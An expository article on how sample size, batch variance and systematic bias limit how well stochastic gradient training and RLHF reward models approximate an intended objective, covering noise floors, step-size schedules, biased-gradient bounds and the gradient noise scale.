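# How sample size and batch variance limit how well training approximates an intended objective

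## The intended objective, its stand-ins and the sampled gradient

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs score well on some measure. The people who set up the training usually want something broader than the measure captures, such as answers that help the person asking. This broader goal is the intended objective, and the measure that a computer can score is the proxy objective. The proxy cannot be computed exactly because it is an average over more situations than anyone can collect, so training estimates it from samples. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the sample size, which is the number of examples or human judgements behind an estimate, and the batch variance, which is how much one small random group of examples differs from the next. Collecting more samples reduces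 the sampling error but not the gap between the proxy and the intended objective.

### An objective as an average

Write w for the parameters, ξ for a situation (a prompt, say, or an image with its label) and f(w; ξ) for the loss, a number that is low when the model does well in that situation. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, define the expected risk as the average loss over all situations, each weighted by how often it occurs:

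R(w) = E[f(w; ξ)]

Nobody can compute this, since nobody knows the full distribution of situations. In practice one averages over the n examples in hand, which gives the empirical risk:

Rₙ(w) = (1/n) · [f(w; ξ₁) + … + f(w; ξₙ)]

For any fixed w, Rₙ is close to R once n is large. This result does not cover a w chosen by training, which selects for low Rₙ. Bottou and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that memorises every training example and guesses on everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but it offers no guarantee on a new example.

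### The gradient and its noise

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small enough move against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent makes such moves from samples. It draws a random mini-batch of B examples (B is the batch size), averages their individual gradients into an estimate g, and updates

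w ← w − α · g

where α is the step size. Then it draws another batch and repeats.

Training uses small batches to save computation. A full pass over the data yields only one exact gradient step, and large data sets contain redundant examples. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the full gradient on the larger set takes ten times as much work and gives the same result.

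The estimate g is unbiased, which means that its average over all the batches that might have come up equals the true gradient. Any single batch is still off, and Balles, Romero and Hennig (2016), in *Coupling Adaptive Batch Sizes with Learning Rates*, state by how much:

variance of g = (variance of the per-example gradients) / B

The rule is exact for independent draws. Most algorithms draw without replacement, and for them it holds approximately if the batch is a small part of the data set. Computation grows in proportion to B, but the standard deviation falls only as 1/√B, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

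A batch average is also roughly normally distributed around the true gradient, so one can estimate how often it has the wrong sign. If a parameter has a true gradient of 1 and a per-example standard deviation of 10, the average over a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1. Zero is then one standard deviation below the true gradient, so about 16% of batches give a gradient with the wrong sign and move the parameter the wrong way. With a batch of 400, the standard deviation is 0.5, zero is two standard deviations below the true gradient, and the share falls to about 2%.

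Those figures change during a run. Suppose the true gradient shrinks to 0.1 as training succeeds, while the gradients of individual examples vary as much as before. The batch of 100 now has the wrong sign 46% of the time, which is close to chance, and getting back to 16% takes a batch of 10,000. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a set of bowl-shaped losses whose lowest points are scattered between −1 and 1. Every example pushes the parameter the same way when it is far outside that interval, but the examples push it in conflicting directions inside the interval, which they call a "region of confusion". This is why a run with a fixed step size and batch size eventually stops improving at some distance above the minimum, called its noise floor.

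An estimate is unbiased only relative to a particular target. A mini-batch from a fixed training set gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of Rₙ, the average over that set. Even a batch as large as the whole set does not correct for the set's peculiarities, which only fresh examples can do. If f measures the wrong thing, the batch still gives an unbiased estimate, but the gradient it estimates is not that of the intended objective.

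### From human judgements to a reward

A loss is fairly easy to write for sorting photographs by subject, but harder for many other tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A reward based on the robot's sensor readings would often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. People can usually recognise a good result even when they cannot define or demonstrate one, so Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. Each such judgement is called a comparison, or preference label. They fitted a reward model, a second network that scores behaviour as the judges would, to these comparisons and trained the agent to score well on it. They used a reward model because asking a human about every attempt would be far too expensive.

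Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually applies the same recipe to language models. The language model writes answers (each one is a rollout), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from "A is better than B" to a score, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden quality r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

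A difference of 0 means even odds. A difference of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model in which a judge perceives each answer's quality plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). This model is generous to human judges because it treats their errors as random slips that become rare once one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues had already doubted that errors become so rare, and assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time however easy the pair, which caps the predicted probability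 at 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise the average of

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

over the collected comparisons, the loss that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. This is again an average over examples, which a computer minimises with mini-batches, so everything above about sampled gradients applies to the reward model too. The loss contains only differences between scores. Add 5 to every score and nothing changes, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own.

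### How far the model has moved

A reward model has seen comparisons of certain kinds of answers. Training against it changes which answers the language model produces, and with that, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses, it changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers therefore usually hold the model near its starting point. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the new model's probabilities and π₀ for those of the starting model,

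KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the starting model gives each a probability of 50%. A shift to 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.37. If the starting model gave one answer only 1% and the new model gives it 50%, the divergence is 1.61. The measure is harshest on a model that favours answers its predecessor found unlikely. It is also lopsided: swap the two models in the second case and the figure is 0.64.

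A real language model has too many possible answers to sum over. Lambert describes sampling answers from the new model instead and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the new and old models assign to them, so the measured distance between the models is also an estimate from a sample.

Some training runs set a hard limit on the divergence, a KL budget (K). Others subtract a penalty, τ times the divergence, from the reward. The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give:

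π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

Errors in the reward therefore affect an answer's odds exponentially. If the reward model scores an answer 0.2 too high and τ is 0.1, that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A stronger penalty reduces this factor, but it also reduces the effect of the correct part of the reward.

### Where error enters

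Several substitutions separate what the designers want from the update the computer applies, and each adds its own error.

| Substitution | Error that enters | Does averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements for the intended objective | Systematic error in the judgements | No |
| A reward model for the judgements | Finite labels | Yes, over more comparisons |
| A sampled gradient for the exact one | Finite batches and rollouts | Yes, over larger batches or more small steps |
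| The parameters at the last step for the best ones | Unfinished optimisation | No, it takes further training |

The statistics behind the last column fit in one line. For an average of n independent samples,

expected squared error = bias² + (variance of one sample) / n

Bias is the part of the error that points the same way on average. It has no n under it.

In an invented example, answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, so unbiased judges would pick it 57% of the time. But B is longer, and every judge unconsciously gives it a bonus of 0.5 for length, so A wins only 45% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, A still wins a majority by chance about one time in seven. With 10,000 it almost never does, so the extra labels make the wrong ranking nearly certain. Length bias is a real problem in RLHF, and Lambert lists it among the method's unexpected challenges. It is harder to say how far the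 problem extends beyond length. RLHF assumes that people judge rationally and in line with their long-term aims. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) contrasts this assumption with work by Kőszegi and Rabin, who hold that human mistakes are systematic.

Judges can also be perfectly consistent but want different things. If half of them rate A above B by 2 and the other half rate B above A by 2, the pooled share preferring A is 50%. The reward model then learns that the answers are equally good, which no judge in the pool believes, and more labels from the same pool won't correct this. Liu and colleagues treat this as a question about the target, because someone has to decide whether the reward should represent the average judge, a particular group or each user separately, and collecting more data can't settle that.

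A different kind of information helps against bias. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers the case where feedback is wrong only in some situations. With a "flagger" that identifies those situations, a finite number of labels is enough to recover the right answer.

Collecting more comparisons reduces the error that comes from finite labels, but that error can still do harm within a single run. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. They attribute this to small data sets, random mini-batches and training that stops after a pass or two. Averaging the ten scores would remove much of the variation that comes from the batches, but not the error that comes from the particular comparisons sampled, which all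 ten models share. Once a developer freezes a reward model and trains against it, its errors are fixed. An answer that it scores 0.2 too high is 0.2 too high in every batch, so variance from training the reward model acts as bias in all the training that follows. Banerjee and Gopalan's analysis assumes that the errors average to zero around the true reward, which leaves out any bias the judges share.

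No step in the procedure checks that the substitutions agree with each other. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra note that developers build the reward model, the training against it and the final evaluation separately, then assume that a rising reward means an improving model.

Unlike the other entries in the table, unfinished optimisation is often deliberate. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train a reward model for only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. Limited computing time forces a similar choice. Bottou and colleagues split the total error of a trained model into approximation error (even the best parameters fall short), estimation error (the examples are finite) and optimisation error (training stopped early). Under a fixed time budget, reducing one of these can raise another. Theorists have since made comparable splits for RLHF.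 For instance, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes between sampling error, which comes from finite prompts and rollouts, and error due to a shift in the reward. More rollouts shrink only the sampling error. All three terms in the split by Bottou and colleagues are measured in R, the average of the loss the designers wrote down, so none of them captures the error from a loss that misstates what the designers wanted.

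## Step sizes and the conditions under which error decays

For a simple loss, one can calculate the noise floor of a training run. The formula shows that smaller steps and larger batches both lower it, though each requires more time or data. Neither reduces the error caused by a gradient that is wrong on average.

### The noise floor of a fixed step

Take a single parameter w and the bowl-shaped loss (h/2)·w². Here h is the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as w moves. The minimum is at w = 0 and the true gradient is hw. A batch of B examples gives hw + e instead, where the noise e averages zero and has variance σ²/B (σ² is the variance of the per-example gradients). One update with step size α turns w into

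w − α(hw + e) = (1 − αh)·w − α·e

So each update shrinks the current error by a factor of 1 − αh and adds fresh noise. Squaring and averaging gives

new average of w² = (1 − αh)² · (old average of w²) + α²σ²/B

The cross term drops out because e averages zero whatever w is. As w² falls, the shrinking removes less and less, but the noise adds the same amount every time. The two balance when the average of w² equals ασ²/(Bh(2 − αh)). Multiplying by h/2 turns this into an excess loss:

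noise floor = ασ² / (2B(2 − αh))

The formula holds for α below 2/h. With larger steps, every update overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the run diverges.

Suppose h = 1, σ² = 100 and α = 0.1. The floor is then about 0.26 with a batch of 10 and about 0.026 with a batch of 100. If the run starts at w = 10, the initial loss is 50, and what remains of it shrinks by 19% per update. It falls to the level of the floor after about 25 updates (250 examples) with the small batch and 36 updates (3,600 examples) with the large one. After that, w mostly fluctuates around the minimum.

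A smaller step lowers the floor much as a larger batch does. With B = 10 and α = 0.01, the floor is 0.025, and the run takes about 380 updates, or 3,800 examples, to reach it. The run with batches of 100 uses nearly the same amount of data, but a computer can process the 100 examples in each batch in parallel, whereas the 380 updates must run one after another.

### How fast the steps should shrink

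Starting with large steps reduces error quickly, and shrinking them later lowers the error that remains. One old method keeps the step size fixed until progress stalls, then halves it. Each halving roughly halves the error floor but also halves the speed of progress, so each stage must last about twice as long as the one before. In the example, the stages with α = 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 take about 11, 22 and 44 updates. Under this schedule, the step size falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

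In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave general conditions for such schedules. With αₜ for the step size at update t, they are

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞

α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The original result also requires unbiased gradients whose variance stays below one fixed limit everywhere, as *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2024) points out.

Requiring the step sizes to have an infinite sum keeps the run from stopping short of the minimum. On the bowl with h = 1, for example, steps of 1/t² starting at t = 2 have a finite sum, and the run never covers more than half of the starting distance to the minimum, even without noise.

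A finite sum of squared step sizes keeps noise from accumulating without limit. This matters most in a direction where the loss is flat, because nothing there pulls the parameter back and each update adds α²σ²/B to the variance of its position. If σ² = 100 and B = 100, a million updates with a fixed step of 0.1 typically move the parameter a distance of 100. With steps of 1/√t, the distance is about 3.8 and keeps growing very slowly. With steps of 1/t, the typical distance levels off at about 1.3.

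For losses of almost any shape, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, show how the two conditions work together. They assume only that the gradient does not change abruptly. In the simplest case they treat, the error in the gradient is proportional to the step size, as happens when training cycles through a data set in a fixed order. Their argument there comes down to one inequality that holds late in the run:

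loss after the update ≤ loss before it − c₁·α·(gradient length)² + c₂·α²

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The term with c₁ is progress and the term with c₂ is harm. Because the squares have a finite sum, the total harm over the whole run is finite. Total progress must then be finite too, unless the loss falls without limit. But if the gradient stayed above some fixed length, progress would add up to infinity, because the step sizes do. So the gradient has to keep coming back towards zero, and a further step in the proof shows that it settles there. For random noise they reach the same conclusion with probability 1, by a longer route, provided that the noise is unbiased and its variance grows no faster than the squared gradient. Vidyasagar (2025), in *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters*, extends conditions of this kind to momentum methods,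 in which each update also carries on part of the previous move.

Practitioners often use schedules that break these rules. Steps of 1/√t, for example, have squares of 1/t, which add up to infinity. On the bowl, any steps that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum still bring the error to zero, because the curvature keeps pulling the parameter back. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, prove a similar result for much more general losses. They require the p-th powers of the steps to have a finite sum for some p above 2, instead of the squares, which allows steps of 1/√t and schedules that shrink even more slowly. In exchange, they assume that the loss rises to infinity in every direction, which rules out endless flat stretches, and they put extra limits on how extreme the gradient noise can be.

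All of these results concern infinitely long runs. Any finite step-size schedule can be extended to a sequence that meets the Robbins–Monro conditions or to one that violates them, so a developer can't use the conditions to decide whether 10,000 updates are enough. That decision requires a convergence rate, which describes how quickly error falls with the number of updates.

### Rates of decay

On the bowl with h = 1, steps of 1/t give an exact answer. The first update has α = 1, which wipes out the starting point and leaves only the noise of the first batch. Each later update averages in the noise of one more batch. After T updates, w is (apart from its sign) the plain average of T batch noises, so its variance is σ²/(BT). Writing N = BT for the total number of examples,

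excess loss = σ²/(2N)

For a fixed total number of examples, the excess loss does not depend on the batch size. With σ² = 100, ten thousand examples give an excess loss of 0.005 whether they are split into 1,000 batches of 10 or 100 batches of 100.

This schedule is fragile, however, because it relies on knowing the curvature. If the developer picks steps of 1/t for a curvature of 1 and the true curvature is 0.1, the starting distance shrinks only roughly as t^−0.1. After a billion updates, about 12% of it remains.

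Error decays more slowly for less well-behaved losses. The 2018 paper *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* lists the standard convergence rates for unbiased gradients.

| Shape of the loss | What the rate measures | Decay over T updates | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex: a bowl with at least some minimum curvature everywhere | Excess loss | 1/T | 10 times as much |
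| Convex: a bowl that may have flat stretches | Excess loss | 1/√T | 100 times as much |
| Smooth but not convex: hills, valleys and saddles | Length of the gradient | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times as much |

For non-convex losses, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* gives a rate of 1/√T for the squared length of the gradient, where T is the number of steps. The length therefore falls as T^(−1/4), and reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples. According to results summarised in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Shyam and Bullins, 2026), no method that uses only unbiased noisy gradients can improve on that exponent in the worst case. With stronger assumptions about the loss, or access to noisy second derivatives, the number of samples falls to the order of ε⁻³.

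### Gradients that are wrong on average

Now add a constant error of 0.5 to every gradient on the bowl with h = 1. The updates no longer settle at 0 but at w = −0.5, where the true gradient and the error cancel. The loss there is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. With steps of 1/t the expected excess loss becomes

0.125 + σ²/(2N)

With σ² = 100, the bias and variance parts are equal at N = 400, for a total of 0.25. Ten times as much data reduces the total to 0.1375, and a hundred times as much to 0.126. The two parts are equal when N = σ²/b², where b is the bias, so halving the bias makes four times as much data worth collecting.

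Adding 0.5 to the gradient of w²/2 gives the gradient of a different loss, w²/2 + 0.5w. The run converges to the minimum of that loss, so a developer who watched only the training loss would see nothing wrong. The same problem arises when training on a proxy objective.

Not every bias leaves a floor. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, bound the squared bias by

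m · (gradient length)² + ζ²

and the two terms have very different effects. If ζ is zero and m is below 1, the bias fades as the gradient does, and the biased gradient still points downhill. Training then reaches the same accuracy as with unbiased gradients, only more slowly. This covers a common trick for saving bandwidth when many machines train together, in which each machine sends only the largest entries of its gradient. If ζ is above zero, part of the bias stays however small the gradient becomes. For bowl-like losses with curvature μ, and with m = 0, Ajalloeian and Stich's bound levels off at

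ζ²/(2μ) + αLσ²/(2μ)

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and σ² is now the variance of the whole batch's gradient. Smaller steps shrink only the part that contains α. With ζ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the other part is 0.125, as in the example.

A constant bias in the gradient can make the error grow, not just keep it above a floor. Ajalloeian and Stich take a loss that rises with a slope of 1 beyond x = 1, and subtract 2 from every gradient. The computed gradient is then −1 beyond x = 1, so every update there moves x further from the minimum, whatever the step size.

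For non-convex losses, Shyam and Bullins prove that Ajalloeian and Stich's guarantees are the best possible for methods that use only gradients. The number of samples worth using grows as the target gets stricter, but levels off at a value proportional to σ²/ζ⁴. Halving the bias ζ therefore makes up to 16 times as much data useful, compared with four times on the bowl.

Other optimisers have the same problem. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives an error of order (log n)/√n after n updates, plus a term for the bias, for Adagrad and RMSProp, which adapt their step sizes. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) likewise derives a neighbourhood below which its general guarantee cannot reduce the error.

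Some biases get smaller over the run because the developer can control their source. The classic case is a gradient estimated from two measurements of the loss, a small distance c apart. Moving the measurements closer together reduces the bias in proportion to c but raises the variance in proportion to 1/c². For convergence, c has to shrink fast enough that the sum of α·c is finite, where α is the step size, which limits the total effect of the bias. It also has to shrink slowly enough that the sum of α²/c² is finite, which limits the noise. With steps of 1/t, a spacing of t^(−1/4) meets both requirements, but a spacing of 1/log t shrinks too slowly, making the sum of α·c infinite.

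Karandikar and Vidyasagar give an example in which a fading bias sends the parameter to infinity. The example is extreme because its update pushes the parameter away from zero even without the bias. On the bowl, any bias that fades to zero eventually does no harm. *Recent Advances in Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Optimization* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2021) gives the general requirement that the step size times the bias and the squared step size times the variance must each have a finite sum. A frozen reward model with a systematic error doesn't meet this requirement, because its bias doesn't fade and the step sizes add up to infinity.

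The other way to lower the floor is to correct the bias. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) studies training on data whose missing values the trainer has filled in, which biases the gradient. If a share p of the values is missing, the bias is of order p and the floor of order p². The paper uses a numerical technique called Richardson extrapolation to reduce the bias to order p² and the floor to order p⁴. With 10% missing, and ignoring constants, the floor drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. The correction depends on knowing how the bias varies with p, and a comparable formula is rarely available for biases in human judgement.

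### Noise that grows as the model moves

The calculations so far treat σ² as the same wherever the parameters are. That fails even when fitting a straight line by least squares, where the differences between examples' gradients grow in proportion to the parameters and the variance grows with their square. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, studied how the variance grows in language models. They describe it with the bound

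variance ≤ G² + C²·rᵃ

where r is the distance of the parameters from their starting values, and G, C and a are constants to be fitted. An exponent of a = 0 means constant variance, and a = 2 is an older model named after Blum and Gladyshev.

The constants were fitted on three sizes of OLMo2, an open family of language models, using text from the web corpus C4. For each model, the experiment moved the untrained parameters by each of 50 distances in ten random directions. At each point, it compared the gradients of 32 small batches with a reference gradient from 512 text sequences. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for the model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for one billion. For ResNet50, an image classifier, they ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 depending on the data set.

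By these fits, the variance doubles at a distance of about 230 for the smallest model and about 530 for the largest. The distance is greater for the largest model, despite its higher exponent, because C fell as the models grew.

A more serious limitation is that these measurements involved no training. Training moves parameters in particular directions and changes what the model has learned along the way. Fazla and colleagues allowed for this only roughly, by doubling the random changes to the output layer, which moves most in real runs. So the exponents describe how variance behaves near an untrained model's parameters, and the variance during an actual training run may follow a different curve.

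Fazla and colleagues prove that, if the bound holds, the number of samples needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows as ε^−(4+a) in the worst case. Their proof uses a loss on which small gradients exist only far from the start, at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The variance there is proportional to ε^−a, which multiplies the usual ε⁻⁴. Halving ε requires 16 times as many samples when a = 0, about 32 times when a = 0.98, about 45 times when a = 1.49 and 64 times when a = 2.

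Stochastic gradient descent provably achieves this rate, for exponents up to 2, if the batch size grows in proportion to the variance bound. Small batches are enough near the start, and larger ones limit the noise later. Momentum allows smaller batches but requires more updates. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the prescribed batch is 19 times smaller and the number of updates is 19 times larger.

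Their practical scheduler multiplies the initial batch size by

1 + (C²/G²)·rᵃ, rounded up to a power of two

and raises the step size with the square root of that multiplier when the optimiser is of the Adam type. They trained the three OLMo2 models on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter and compared the scheduler with a small and a large fixed batch on the same number of tokens. The losses below are on held-out text, averaged over three runs.

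| Model size | Small fixed batch | Large fixed batch | Growing batch | Updates with growing batch, relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 | 8.8% |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 | 8.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 | 5.3% |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss at every size. It cut training time by much less than it cut the number of updates, because each update processes more text. With the growing batch, the largest model took about 29 hours to train instead of 36, while the large fixed batch took under 28.

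These results support growing the batch more strongly than they support the explanation for why it helps. Fazla and colleagues did not compare their scheduler with one that grows the batch on a fixed timetable or one based on the gradient noise scale, so the gain may not depend on measuring distance. They tuned the step size only for the small batch and scaled it for the others, which favours the small batch and may have hurt the large one's results. The small batch fell behind the large one on the two bigger models, as expected in theory from their higher exponents, but those models also trained on six and ten times as much text, which could have the same effect. The theorems cover plain and momentum gradient descent with a fixed step, while the language-model runs used AdamW with a step size that rises and then falls.

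The ResNet50 experiments show that lowering the training loss can stop helping on new data. These models trained on two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and saw the same images 200 times. The growing batch reached a lower training loss than the small batch, but the small batch had the lowest loss on new images. In the language-model runs, every batch was new text, so lowering the training loss also lowered the loss on unseen text.

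### What a small gradient guarantees

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorems that apply to them are mostly about the length of the gradient. A gradient of zero marks a stationary point, which can be the best minimum, a poor local minimum, or a saddle from which the loss falls in some directions. Jin and colleagues prove that the loss converges to its value at some stationary point, but they don't guarantee which one. A small but nonzero gradient rules out even less. If the loss falls by 0.01 per unit of distance for 1,000 units, the gradient is tiny all the way, but the loss is 10 higher at the top than at the bottom.

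The guarantees also often apply to an average over the run, while developers usually keep the model from the last update. Fazla and colleagues, for instance, bound the squared gradient averaged over all updates, which is the same as its expected value at an update picked at random.

To get from a small gradient to a low loss, one needs an assumption that connects them. The usual choice is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which

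excess loss ≤ (gradient length)² / (2μ)

for some positive μ, everywhere. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, even if the loss is not convex. Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove that under this condition stochastic gradient descent converges as fast as the best possible rate for convex losses, and Vidyasagar obtains convergence rates for momentum methods too. How much the condition is worth depends on μ. A gradient of length 0.1 puts the excess loss below 0.005 if μ is 1, but only below 50 if μ is 0.0001. For a large language model a developer has no practical way to measure μ, because it depends on the whole loss surface, including regions that the run never visits.

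## Measuring gradient noise and choosing a batch size

Developers can measure how noisy the gradient is at the current parameters, though they can't measure the shape of the whole loss surface. They use the noise measurement mainly to choose a batch size. Up to a point, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates a run needs, but past that point the extra examples add little.

### Progress from a single update

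Let G be the true gradient at parameters w, and g the average gradient of a batch of B examples. For a small step size α, the loss after one update is approximately

L(w − αg) ≈ L(w) − α·Gᵀg + ½α²·gᵀHg

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction, as h did for the one-parameter bowl. The middle term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last is the cost of overshooting where the loss curves. Averaging over all the batches that might have come up gives

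average loss after the update ≈ L(w) − α|G|² + ½α²·[GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

where |G| is the length of the gradient, Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The noise leaves the gain alone, because g is right on average, but it adds to the overshoot. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, choose the α that minimises this expression and get

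best step size = α_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

improvement in loss = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

Here α_max is the best step size with an exact gradient, ΔL_max is the resulting improvement in loss, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If the batch size equals the noise scale, the denominator is 2, so the update achieves half the improvement possible with an exact gradient.

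| Batch size relative to the noise scale | Progress per update, relative to the best possible | Progress per example, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% | 9% |

The Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and leaves the simplified noise scale:

tr(Σ) / |G|²

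The simple noise scale is the summed variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. On the bowl with h = 1 and σ² = 100, it is 100 at w = 1 and 10,000 at w = 0.1, so the useful batch size grows as training approaches the minimum.

### From one update to a whole run

Suppose the noise scale stayed constant. A run with batch size B would then need 1 + B_noise/B times as many updates as a run with exact gradients. Call the number of updates T and the number of examples N = BT, and let T_min and N_min be the smallest values of each that can reach a given loss. Then

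T = T_min·(1 + B_noise/B)

N = N_min·(1 + B/B_noise)

and eliminating B gives the trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018:

(T/T_min − 1)·(N/N_min − 1) = 1

In real runs the noise scale changes, so they trained at many batch sizes, fitted T_min and N_min to the results, and defined the critical batch size as N_min/T_min. If a task needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 1 million examples, its critical batch size is 100, and the trade-off looks like this:

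| Batch size | Updates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50,000 | 1.25 million |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 400 | 12,500 | 5 million |

McCandlish and colleagues then compared the critical batch size with the simplified noise scale, averaged over each run. For classifying ImageNet photographs, the noise scale was 30,000 images and the critical batch size 15,000. For a language model, they were 150,000 and 100,000 tokens. The match was worse for an agent playing the video game Dota one against one, with a noise scale of 300,000 frames and a critical batch size of 3 million, and for a small image autoencoder, with 2 and 40 images. A developer could still use the noise scale to decide whether to try batches of hundreds or of hundreds of thousands, which was useful when people mostly found out by trial and error.

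### Measuring with two batches

Nobody needs the full matrix Σ to compute its trace. The average squared length of a batch gradient is

|G|² + tr(Σ)/B

so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns. Suppose the average squared length is 13.5 at B = 8 and 2.5625 at B = 64. Then

|G|² = (64 × 2.5625 − 8 × 13.5) / (64 − 8) = 56/56 = 1

tr(Σ) = (13.5 − 2.5625) / (1/8 − 1/64) = 10.9375/0.109375 = 100

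and the simplified noise scale is 100. These measurements cost almost nothing when several machines share a batch. With eight machines that each process 8 examples, the gradient on each machine gives the first figure and the average over all of them gives the second.

The subtraction makes the result sensitive to error. If the second figure came out as 2.4, about 6% too low, the estimated noise scale would be about 125. If it came out as 1.6, the estimate of |G|² would be negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep a running average of each quantity and divide only at the end, since a ratio of two noisy estimates is biased.

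The step size also affects the measured noise scale. Once a run on the bowl has settled at its noise floor, the formula for the floor gives the average squared gradient, and the noise scale works out to B(2 − αh)/(αh). With h = 1 and batches of 10, that is 190 for a step size of 0.1 and 1,990 for a step size of 0.01. The noise scale differs on the same task because smaller steps keep the parameter closer to the minimum, where the gradient is weaker. In real networks, McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose 16-fold when they cut the ratio of step size to batch size 16-fold partway through a run, and returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A measurement is therefore useful only if it comes from a run with a well-tuned step size.

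This procedure uses only gradients of the proxy objective, so it cannot detect how that objective differs from the intended one. If every gradient on the bowl has a constant error of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a biased gradient, the two-batch method gives |G|² = 0.25 and a noise scale of 400 at w = 0, the minimum of the intended loss. The suggested batch size is therefore 400, even though the updates move the parameter away from that minimum. Choosing a batch size this way reduces training time or compute, but it does not bring the proxy objective closer to the intended one.

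### Testing the noise scale on newer models

The 2018 experiments came before today's language models. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs: 180 of an image classifier, 178 of GPT-style language models and 75 of diffusion models, which generate images. The models had 11 million to 1 billion parameters. For each batch size, they kept the step size that worked best.

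At the same training loss, models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale. Larger models ended with higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. A developer could therefore measure the noise scale on a small model and apply the result to a larger one, at least within the tested range. The kind of task mattered far more than model size. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for language models and tens of thousands of images for the classifier, but only hundreds of images for the diffusion models.

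The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size for classification and underestimated it for both generative tasks. The overestimate is partly due to how the critical batch size is defined. Aach and colleagues count a batch as critical when it needs 20% more examples than a small reference batch, whereas a run at the 2018 critical batch size needs twice the minimum. By the 2018 formula, a 20% overhead above the minimum occurs at one fifth of that batch size, so even a perfect noise scale should look too high under the 20% definition. For the classifier, the gap largely closed when Aach and colleagues allowed 50%. The definition cannot explain the underestimates for the generative tasks, because it makes the noise scale look too high, and those underestimates persisted at every threshold they tried. Most settings had only one run each, but a second set of classifier runs gave nearly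 the same noise scales.

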